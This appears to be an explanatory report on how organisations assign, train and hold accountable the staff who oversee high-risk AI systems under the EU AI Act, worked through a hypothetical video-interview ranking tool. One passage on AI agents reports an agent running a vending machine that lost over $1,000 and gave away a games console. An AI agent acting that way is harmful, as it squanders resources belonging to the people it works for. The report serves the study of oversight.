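# Staff who oversee AI systems in use: how they are assigned, trained and required to report

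## What it means to oversee an AI system in use

Human oversight of an AI system means watching the system while an organisation uses it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Operators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories have supervised machines in this way for decades. The use of AI has extended this work to hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require organisations that use AI for certain consequential decisions to assign oversight to competent people.

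### An employer that ranks its applicants

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants by their self-recorded video interviews. One part of the tool transcribes the applicants' answers, and another, built on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, turns each transcript into a score from 0 to 100 percent fit. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The tool is known to make transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the applicant's score.

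The original case covers only the employer's own staff, who are listed in the first three rows below. The AI Act adds the provider and the regulator.

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (the recruiter) | One applicant at a time: the video, the score, a warning about word errors and sound quality | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently |
| Technician responsible for the system | Benchmarks and fairness measures across all applicants, with alerts when a figure leaves its bounds | Warn colleagues, stop the tool |
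| Compliance officer | Problems that the other two report | Judge whether a report shows unfair treatment, stop the tool, propose a fix |
| Provider (the software company) | Its own tests, and what it collects from customers about the tool in use | Correct the tool for every customer |
| Regulator | Reports of serious incidents, and documents it asks for | Order the provider to correct or withdraw the tool |

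Suppose that transcription errors lower second-language speakers' interview scores by five points on average. The hiring manager sees a 61 that should have been a 66, and nothing about the score looks wrong. The technician can find the gap by sorting a few hundred scores by group. But such a gap can have several causes, and the compliance officer, who must decide whether this one amounts to discrimination, learns of it only if the technician reports it. A provider with fifty customers might spot within a week a gap that a small employer would never have enough applicants to notice, but only if those customers send it information. The regulator is furthest from the interviews and depends on all the others for information.

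### Provider, deployer and high-risk system

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking tool for itself would hold both roles, since "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. When the provider and deployer are separate, the main written link between them is the instructions for use, in which the provider explains what the system is for and how to use it properly.

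A high-risk AI system is one that falls under the Act's strictest duties for permitted AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. It can also qualify if its use is listed in an annex to the Act. Hiring tools qualify through this list, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

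The draft guidelines give employers little room to avoid a high-risk classification by pointing out that a human recruiter makes the final choice. DLA Piper, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, interprets them as basing the classification on an AI hiring tool's actual influence, so a tool whose output heavily shapes which candidates advance can be high-risk even though a recruiter formally decides.

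### Monitoring, intervention and the overseer

Gaube and colleagues' working definition describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Several people or organisations may share the work, and software may support it. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

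An overseer is someone to whom the organisation has formally given the job, along with training and a place in its structure. A recruiter who happens to notice an odd score has done something useful but is not an overseer, because oversight must be deliberate. Oversight is also judged by its effect on harm, so a list of names on an organisation chart is weak evidence of it.

Monitoring means ongoing observation of the system against a yardstick, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat it as signal detection, which can fail at three points. The overseer may never receive the relevant information, may receive it but not notice it, or may notice it but misread it. In the hiring case, the tool might give no warning about word errors, the warning might sit in a corner of a crowded screen, or the manager might see it and blame the applicant's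 diction.

Intervention is any action the overseer then takes, from correcting one output to halting the process or having the system retrained. It requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is practical at that moment. A hiring manager with four hundred videos to get through in an afternoon can't practically intervene, even with the authority to ignore any score.

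### Approving decisions and supervising a process

Companies and lawyers use "human in the loop" for almost any human presence near an AI system, but the phrase covers two quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is *in* the loop if no decision can be made without their contribution, and *on* the loop if the decision is made by default but they could have blocked, changed or overridden it.

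A well-known scale of automation from 2000 places approving a system's actions and supervising them at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step up in the machine's authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has. By their distinction, someone whose sign-off is compulsory acts as a gate even if signing off has become routine, while someone who watches a running process and chooses not to intervene is still supervising it.

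A person's oversight role depends on which step of the process you consider. The interview tool produces scores on its own, so the hiring manager is on the loop for scoring. For invitations, the same manager is a gate, because nobody gets an interview until the manager picks them. If the employer began automatically rejecting everyone who scored below 40 percent, but let the manager reverse those decisions, the manager would only be supervising the rejections.

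A person can also supervise a system before or after it runs. Baum and Laux call supervision synchronous when the person can still change a decision before it takes effect, and asynchronous when the person reviews logs or audits afterwards and can only improve later decisions. They add an anticipatory form, in which someone sets limits on what the system may do before it runs and revises them based on how it behaves. Supervision is synchronous as long as the decision can still be changed, however much time has passed. For example, a manager who checks a week's rejections on Friday, before the emails go out, is supervising synchronously.

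Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone on the supervising side who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. By this definition, approving decisions is never oversight in itself. Ordinary usage is looser, and Baum and Laux do not present their taxonomy as an account of the AI Act's own terms. The stricter usage is still useful in practice, because an employer can't tell from the number of approvals whether anyone would have caught a bad score.

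Often the only plausible overseer is the person who already makes the decisions. Baum and Laux accept this but warn that someone who has to act for the process to work loses some of the distance that oversight requires. That person also becomes more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A hiring manager shows this bias if they watch a strong interview but reject the applicant because of a score of 38 percent.

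Long use of an AI system can also make an overseer less independent in ways that are harder to see. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts its method of assessing risk, so that even the clinician's overrides are based partly on the system's assessment of the patient. They suggest screens that show where the user's judgment differs from independent benchmarks, and a separate overseer further from the front line. They expect these measures to reduce the conflict between the two roles but do not claim that they remove it.

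### The task layer and the oversight layer

The framework of Gaube and colleagues divides any use of AI into a task layer and an oversight layer, where that separate overseer works. The task layer consists of the job, the AI system, any people who work with it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds it and has the same kinds of parts: an oversight task, the people who carry it out, their tools, and the time and procedures the organisation gives them. Overseers repeatedly monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide, intervene and check what the intervention did.

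The framework distinguishes real-time, systemic and compliance oversight within its oversight layer. A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans would need all three. Real-time oversight concerns single outputs, as when a radiologist spots a false alarm and corrects that patient's report. Systemic oversight concerns patterns over days or weeks. A clinical safety officer monitors the tool's accuracy for drift, and the hospital may respond by limiting the tool to certain groups of patients or asking for it to be retrained. Compliance oversight concerns legal and contractual duties, as when a compliance officer uses reports from patients to insist on retraining.

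Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but the compliance staff in their examples work from other people's reports and, in air traffic control, from scheduled audits. The examples seem closer than the definition to how compliance departments operate.

The layers are roles that depend on each other, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can correct each report but cannot retrain the tool, so the problem has to be reported to someone who can. In the hiring case, every layer is supposed to report to the others. When the researchers wrote this down, they found a gap, because each of the two formally designated overseers could leave a problem to the other.

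The framework came out of a week-long research seminar in Germany in 2025. Its twenty authors include Baum and Laux, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support. The researchers applied the framework on paper to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that a structured description can expose gaps in an oversight arrangement, but the researchers did not test whether staff who use the framework catch more errors.

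How much an organisation should expect of its overseers depends on what it wants from them. Gaube and colleagues list three aims, in rising order of difficulty:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of what it can do. The hiring manager watches the video because the transcript is unusable. This takes enough awareness of the situation to pick up the task safely.
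- Error detection: a person recognises that a normal-looking output is wrong and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is visible at all, whether this overseer can recognise it, and whether the available remedy works.
- Synergy: a person overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, ideally to the point where human and machine together do better than either would separately.

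An overseer can be good at catching errors and still not achieve synergy, where the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. Suppose the tool misjudges 10 applicants in 100. The manager corrects 6 of those scores but also overturns 8 that were right. That leaves 12 errors, 4 that the manager missed and 8 that the manager introduced, so the employer would have done better to accept the tool's scores unchanged. An organisation that records only the errors its staff caught will not see the ones they introduced.

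### When the European duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, including those on oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the dates because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were running late. This amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

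The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but according to Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and Council both preferred fixed dates.

A ranking tool that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption applies to the type and model, so an employer that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 would still be exempt. Software companies revise such tools often, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on which revisions count as significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not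 changed.

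## Dividing responsibility among the provider, the deployer and named people

The AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, which must choose those people and equip them for the work. The deployer still depends on design choices the provider made before the sale. For example, even a well-trained recruiter can do little about a bad score if the hiring tool doesn't show the transcript.

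### What the provider must build in

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A provider can build a safeguard into the system, such as an alert when a recording is too noisy to transcribe. It can also specify a safeguard for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter watch every video that triggers the alert. The Act allows either or both, as long as the safeguards match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

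Article 14(4) then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. For the interview tool, they might look like this:

- Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults. The hiring manager knows that the tool makes more errors with noisy recordings and second-language speakers.
- Stay aware of automation bias. The manager knows that a low score can colour how an applicant comes across on video.
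- Interpret the output correctly. The manager knows what "61 percent fit" measures and doesn't take it for a 61 percent chance of doing the job well.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Here that could mean that scoring stops but no application disappears and nobody receives a rejection.

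The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider's duties depend on the case. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the list is uneven. They consider the stop button concrete but say the duty to enable proper understanding leaves much open. They add that automation bias is only one of many biases that can mislead an overseer, and that the list covers the system's output but not its input.

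That omission matters in hiring because the error starts in the recording. A manager could understand the score and still not know that the tool got the applicant's words wrong. Article 26(4) requires deployers to check that input data is relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control it, and applicants record their own videos.

A provider may also lack information that it and the deployer need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on an example recruitment system. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts both into numerical form, scores the match and draws up a shortlist for human recruiters. Part of this work is done by another company's general-purpose AI model. The recruitment system's provider is responsible for the whole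 system but may lack the technical information about the model that it needs to prove compliance. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the employer, which is further removed from the model's developer, may then struggle to oversee the system. Because the study is a design exercise, it identifies where information could go missing but not how often it does.

Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider and the company that supplies the model to specify in a written contract what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

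Article 14(5) adds a check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as cameras that match faces against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these people are gates, because the deployer cannot act on a match without them.

Much of the protection comes from requiring the two reviewers to check each match separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 100 gets past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, close to 10 in 100 do. Real pairs probably fall in between, because a face that fools one person is more likely to fool another. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border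 control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These exceptions cover some of the most likely users of such systems.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies, but its duties under other laws still apply.

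The Act doesn't specify the number of overseers, their job title or their minimum hours. An employer with thirty staff could give the whole task to one recruiter, and a bank could set up a department for it. Later paragraphs of Article 26 require the deployer to monitor the system and report problems, which it can hardly do without assigning someone to look for them.

Some deployers must also describe their oversight in writing before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment has to cover:

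- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight under the instructions for use
- what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when something in it changes. A city council that bought the interview tool would have to do all of this, but an ordinary private employer would not, even if it scored ten times as many applicants. The private employer may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law.

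The 2026 amendments adopted by the European Parliament and Council let deployers that owe both documents cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. A local council that does so has to check that the text it reuses covers the overseers, because a data protection assessment may describe storage and access in detail but include little about who watches the scores.

### When an employer takes on the provider's duties

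An employer can become a provider without writing any software. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the employer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is probably the easiest to make by accident. A human resources department that sets up a general-purpose assistant to sift CVs has changed the assistant's purpose to hiring. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026), a post on a law-firm blog, gives an agent for sifting CVs as an example of how an organisation can become a provider. The department must then meet all the requirements of Article 14, including the design of the oversight features, even if it has not yet assigned any overseers.

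Accounts of the Commission's draft guidelines differ on whether a recruiter's final say can ever keep a tool out of the high-risk class. The blog quotes the draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) gives a narrower account, in which a system stays high-risk if the person cannot in fact overturn its output. The two accounts could therefore lead to different classifications of a tool when the recruiter can and does overturn its scores. An employer would be unwise to rely on the narrower account while the guidelines are still a draft.

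When the roles shift, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

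The boundaries of responsibility are still uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, reported that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how responsibilities are divided between suppliers and on what counts as a substantial modification.

AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, make responsibility even harder to divide. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system with clear limits at release, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for everyone involved. They describe experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. By late 2025 the agent was doing much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.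 A provider's tests may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave with other users. An employer that connects a CV-sifting agent to its email and calendar also changes what the agent can do, perhaps without modifying the agent itself.

### Competence, training, authority and support

The EU AI Act does not define the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires for overseers, so each organisation has to work out what these mean for its own system.

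The competence an overseer needs depends on which errors they have to recognise. In the hiring case of Gaube and colleagues, the hiring manager must be able to judge an interview without the score, the technician must understand performance measures, and the compliance officer must recognise unfair treatment. Seniority is a poor substitute for any of these skills. A head of human resources who has not assessed an interview in ten years may be worse at spotting a bad score than a recruiter in their second year. An organisation is more likely to choose the right overseer if it lists the likely errors first.

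Training has to prepare the overseer for this particular system and task. This duty, in Article 26, is separate from the general duty on AI literacy, and the July 2026 amendments softened only the general duty. A one-hour introduction to AI for all staff would therefore be weak evidence that the hiring manager can oversee the interview tool.

Authority means that the overseer can act and the action has an effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or actions that the workplace disregards by default. A manager whose contract permits them to ignore any score has little authority if the software fills the invitation list from the ranking and only a director can edit the list. So the organisation has to check software permissions as well as the job description.

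Sterz and colleagues note that even overseers with real authority to override a system may leave a bad output alone if they must file a report after every override and fear they can't justify the change. To avoid this, the employer could ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the manager accepted the score, so that overriding would take no more effort than agreeing.

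Support covers what an overseer can't supply alone: time, tools, access to specialists and a manager who backs unpopular decisions. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. An employer that expects 60 assessments a day from every recruiter has to lower the target for a recruiter who also oversees the tool. Article 14(5) requires the two people who check a biometric match to have competence, training and authority. It does not mention support, but the general duty in Article 26(2) still covers anyone with an oversight role.

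### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues approach the same problem from the other end, by asking when a person can reliably reduce a risk. They propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest match in the AI Act | How it could fail in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | The abilities to override and stop; authority | The manager corrects a score after the rejection email has gone out |
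| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | The abilities to understand and interpret; competence and training | The manager sees the score but not the transcript |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and follow through, which takes attention | Awareness of automation bias; the abilities to override and stop | After 200 videos, the manager's mind wanders |
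| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due weight to other interests | Little direct equivalent | The manager's bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave room for judgment in their four conditions. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and oversight can be more or less effective. Their work is also conceptual. They suggest sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from domain expertise to exhaustion, but say that some of the links between these factors and the conditions still need considerable empirical research.

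The comparison shows that the Act has no rule on intentions. Sterz and colleagues say this is because the legal text focuses on actions, though they expect the Act's large penalties to encourage good conduct. Those penalties give the employer a reason to want good oversight, but they may not motivate the recruiter who does it.

Sterz and colleagues give a hiring example of how intentions can go wrong without bad faith. A manager has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite extra people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict. Training can't resolve this conflict, so the employer has to change the job, for instance by letting the manager invite more people than usual when the transcripts are doubtful.

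Self-control also depends partly on the organisation. According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles in which almost nothing happens cannot help but drift off, and the oversight then fails even though the person is competent and well-meaning. The word "support" in Article 26(2) could arguably cover breaks, rotation and a sensible caseload, but the text does not say so.

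### A role sheet for the ranking tool

Two general frameworks outline how an organisation can divide responsibility for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, calls on top management to assign responsibilities and authority, and includes a process for staff to report concerns. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in the same year for voluntary use, calls for documented roles, executive responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and clear responsibility for switching off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Both are meant for any organisation, so they do not specify who should oversee a particular output, such as an interview score.

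The template by Gaube and colleagues is more detailed. For each kind of oversight, it has fields for the overseer's abilities, authority, duties and intentions, which signals they watch and how often, how they decide, and what they can do. It also has a field for how the oversight tools might fail, such as a dashboard that runs on old data.

The sheet below applies this to the interview tool. The three overseers and their powers to stop the tool come from Gaube and colleagues' hiring case. The deadlines, thresholds, deputies and accountable executive are additions for illustration. A real sheet would have a person's name in every row.

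| Question | Who | What the entry settles |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches outputs? | Hiring manager | Watches every video with a sound or word-error warning and 20 random others a week; sets the score aside if the transcript is unreliable |
| Who watches trends? | Technician | Compares average scores by language group every Monday; reports any gap above three points the same day |
| Who judges whether a gap is unfair? | Compliance officer | Decides within five working days and records the reasons |
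| Who may stop the tool? | Technician or compliance officer | Either can act alone; the hiring manager can ask for a stop and gets an answer the same day |
| Who covers absences? | A trained deputy for each role | If no deputy is available, scoring stops and recruiters assess applicants without it |
| Who answers for it? | An executive outside the recruitment team | Approves the sheet, provides time and staff, and decides when a stopped tool may restart |

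The deadlines and thresholds address a weakness in the hiring case of Gaube and colleagues, where overseers intervene at their own discretion, within their training and duties. The researchers noticed that each overseer could then leave a problem to another. With a three-point threshold and a same-day deadline, the technician can't reasonably assume that compliance is already looking into a gap.

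Deciding who may stop the tool is harder. In the hiring case, the manager can ignore scores but can't halt the system, despite being the first to see a run of garbled transcripts. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control case, controllers can override the software and also disable a faulty system themselves. They may have only moments to respond to a dangerous recommendation, while most hiring decisions can wait a few hours. In hiring, it may be enough to let the manager request a stop, as long as someone answers before the next batch of rejections goes out.

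The hiring case has no entry for absences. If the technician goes on holiday for two weeks, the tool keeps scoring and nobody would notice a widening gap. A deputy needs the same training, software permissions and time as the technician. For a small employer, this may be the most expensive item on the sheet, and it may be cheaper to stop the scoring during absences than to train a second technician.

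The accountable executive should sit outside recruitment because the hiring manager in this case has to finish hiring quickly and reports to a group leader. If that group leader also controlled restarts, pressure to fill posts could determine whether the system restarts. Similarly, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

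### American and Korean rules

The closest federal equivalent in the United States is memorandum M-25-21, which applies only to the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued it in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

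Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide for human oversight and intervention, and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave them a year to put these practices in place. It also requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, which the EU Act does not require of deployers.

The senior person responsible is easier to find under the American approach than under the AI Act, but this officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The AI Act gives nobody inside a deploying organisation a comparable power over Article 26(2).

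Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact", for AI in listed fields that include healthcare, hiring and lending. Businesses that develop such AI, or that offer products and services built on it, must manage its risks, protect users, arrange for people to manage and supervise it, and keep records. Under the Act's definitions, an employer that only uses a ranking tool it bought seems to count as a user, not as one of these businesses. The duty to arrange supervision would then fall on the tool's supplier, which does not see how the hiring manager uses it. The EU places a separate duty on deployers, which covers the employer's use of the tool.

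### Blame without control

Naming an overseer also creates someone to blame, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

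The interview tool could easily produce such a case. Suppose the employer wrongly rejects 300 second-language speakers, and its spokesperson explains that a trained manager had the power to ignore any score. The statement is true, but the manager had one afternoon to review 400 videos, couldn't see the transcripts, and was never told about the pattern that the technician's dashboard would have shown.

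Article 26(2) of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for assigning oversight staff and for giving them authority and support. An employer that appoints someone without giving them time or real power has itself broken the rule, and the manager's caseload would be evidence against it. The account of Sterz and colleagues supports the same judgment on moral grounds. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access (the relevant knowledge) and self-control. The manager in this example lacked at least epistemic access, so the blame belongs higher up.

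This protection has limits. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their idea of responsibility as a model for the law, where definitions vary widely. Article 26 does not stop an employer from disciplining the manager, which can happen long before a regulator looks at the case. And since the Act does not define "support", the employer can argue that a help page and a phone number were enough. Overseers have a good reason to ask for a signed role sheet with hours and caseloads, because it would make that argument harder.

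Ben Green's 2022 critique would apply even to an overseer with plenty of time and authority. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many rely on human discretion to keep algorithms in check. He argued that people often cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that a human overseer can then lend legitimacy to a flawed system. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his proposal, institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before they require oversight.

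Sterz and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss human oversight altogether, though they accept that the evidence is mixed. People follow wrong outputs and override correct ones, and training and confidence scores have not helped consistently. But operators have caught automated errors in some settings, and research has identified conditions that help them.

The legal duties address Elish's concern better than Green's. A manager who receives the required support may still be unable to tell that a fluent-looking transcript is wrong. Article 14 helps somewhat, because a provider may not sell a high-risk system that people cannot effectively oversee. But Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not require a trial before launch to check whether the assigned staff notice known errors. The impact assessment under Article 27 must describe the oversight, but a council could thoroughly describe an arrangement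 in which staff catch no errors.

### What a regulator can check

Bauer makes a related argument about enforcement. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, which is a standard of capability. A regulator can see that an employer assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy for that capability. Two employers could have identical role sheets and training certificates even if one's hiring manager catches eight out of ten bad scores and the other's catches one.

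As evidence, Bauer cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This shows that qualified people can make mistakes by relying on a machine, but the figure is a share of errors, not an error rate. The study also did not compare clinicians with and without a formal oversight role, so a regulator can't use it to judge how much a record of assignment and training is worth.

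Bauer's own solution is for a provider of expert services to back its claim to have capable people with a promise to pay if the work fails. If a failure would cost the client €10,000 and the client could prove only half of all failures, the provider would have to promise €20,000 for each proven failure to cover the client's losses on average. A court that enforces only compensation for actual loss would cut the sum to €10,000, which would no longer cover those losses.

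In Bauer's model, this gets worse when the software that checks the work uses the same underlying AI model as the software that produced it. Both will tend to miss the same errors, so the client can prove fewer failures. The promise has to grow with the share of failures that nobody can prove.

The model is a conditional argument with calibrated figures, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted maintaining human capability as a reason to enforce the larger sum. He discloses that he also runs a compliance advisory firm. Hiring poses a further difficulty because the rejected applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the software company, and a payment between those two would not give the applicant a second interview.

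Regulators could instead test the capability directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. For the interview tool, an inspector could add 50 recordings with known transcription errors to the hiring manager's normal workload and count how many the manager catches. The inspector would also have to count how many correct scores the manager overturned, because otherwise a manager could pass by distrusting everything. Such a test takes far more staff time than reading a file, and the inspector would have to repeat it after major changes to the tool or the team.

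## What overseers are taught and how well the training works

The AI Act contains two training duties. Article 4 covers everyone who works with an organisation's AI systems. It concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Article 26(2) covers only the people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system.

### Literacy for all staff, training for overseers

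Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they use the AI and whom it affects. They must also cover contractors who operate a system on the organisation's behalf.

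The preamble to the amending law justifies the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller companies. The Commission and the member states now have to support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the old duty already applied only "to their best extent", as a legal guide on Mondaq pointed out before the amendment. The change matters most when training fails. If a recruiter attends a suitable course and still believes the interview tool never makes mistakes, the employer has probably complied with the new Article 4.

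The same employer could not safely assign that recruiter to oversee the tool. The amendments leave Article 26 unchanged, so Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence as well as training, and someone who has taken a good course but still can't do the job does not meet that requirement.

The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, whatever the system's risk, but the European Parliament and Council delayed the overseers' duty for hiring systems until December 2027. Until then, the Act requires employers to give hiring managers only general training. For exempt older tools, this could remain true for years.

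### Formats, certificates and records

The European Commission has never prescribed a training course. Its *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the July amendment, states that the choice of measures depends on the organisation, its staff and its systems. The Commission warns that asking staff to read the instructions for use may be ineffective and insufficient, and suggests that high-risk systems may need additional measures. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that organisations do not have to issue certificates and can rely on internal records.

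The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, interprets the amended Article 4 the same way on its *AI literacy* page. Organisations need no certificate, AI officer or advance check by the authorities. The regulator recommends that they record what they taught, for how long and to whom, and that they repeat the training when systems change. Its suggested content starts with the basics of data and AI, moves on to the organisation's own systems and their risks, and ends with training for particular roles, which is where a course for overseers fits.

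Training records could matter a lot after something goes wrong. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. According to the Mondaq guide, the EU's AI Office considers enforcement more likely when there is evidence that poor training led to an incident. The guide recommends following the training with a short, documented competency test, which would at least show what the hiring manager had learned, while an attendance list would show only that the manager attended.

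### A curriculum for the interview tool

The Act doesn't set a syllabus for overseers, but the abilities listed in Article 14(4) cover most of what one would include. The table below adds reporting to those abilities and applies them to the hiring manager, with example tests.

| What the overseer learns | For the hiring manager | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Which jobs and which kinds of interview the tool is meant for | Describe ten planned uses, some outside the tool's purpose, and ask which ones to refuse |
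| Known errors | Noisy recordings and second-language speech lead to more wrong words | Play recordings next to their transcripts and have the manager mark the mistakes |
| Reading the output | What "61 percent fit" measures and how far a few wrong words can move it | Show applicants with close scores and ask whether the difference should count |
| Automation bias | A score can change how an applicant comes across on video | Have the manager rate interviews before and after seeing the score |
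| Overriding and stopping | When to set a score aside and how to request a stop | Run a timed drill in a copy of the software and check that the change reaches the invitation list |
| Reporting | Which problems go to the technician, which go to compliance, and how quickly | Describe several incidents and have the manager write and send each report |

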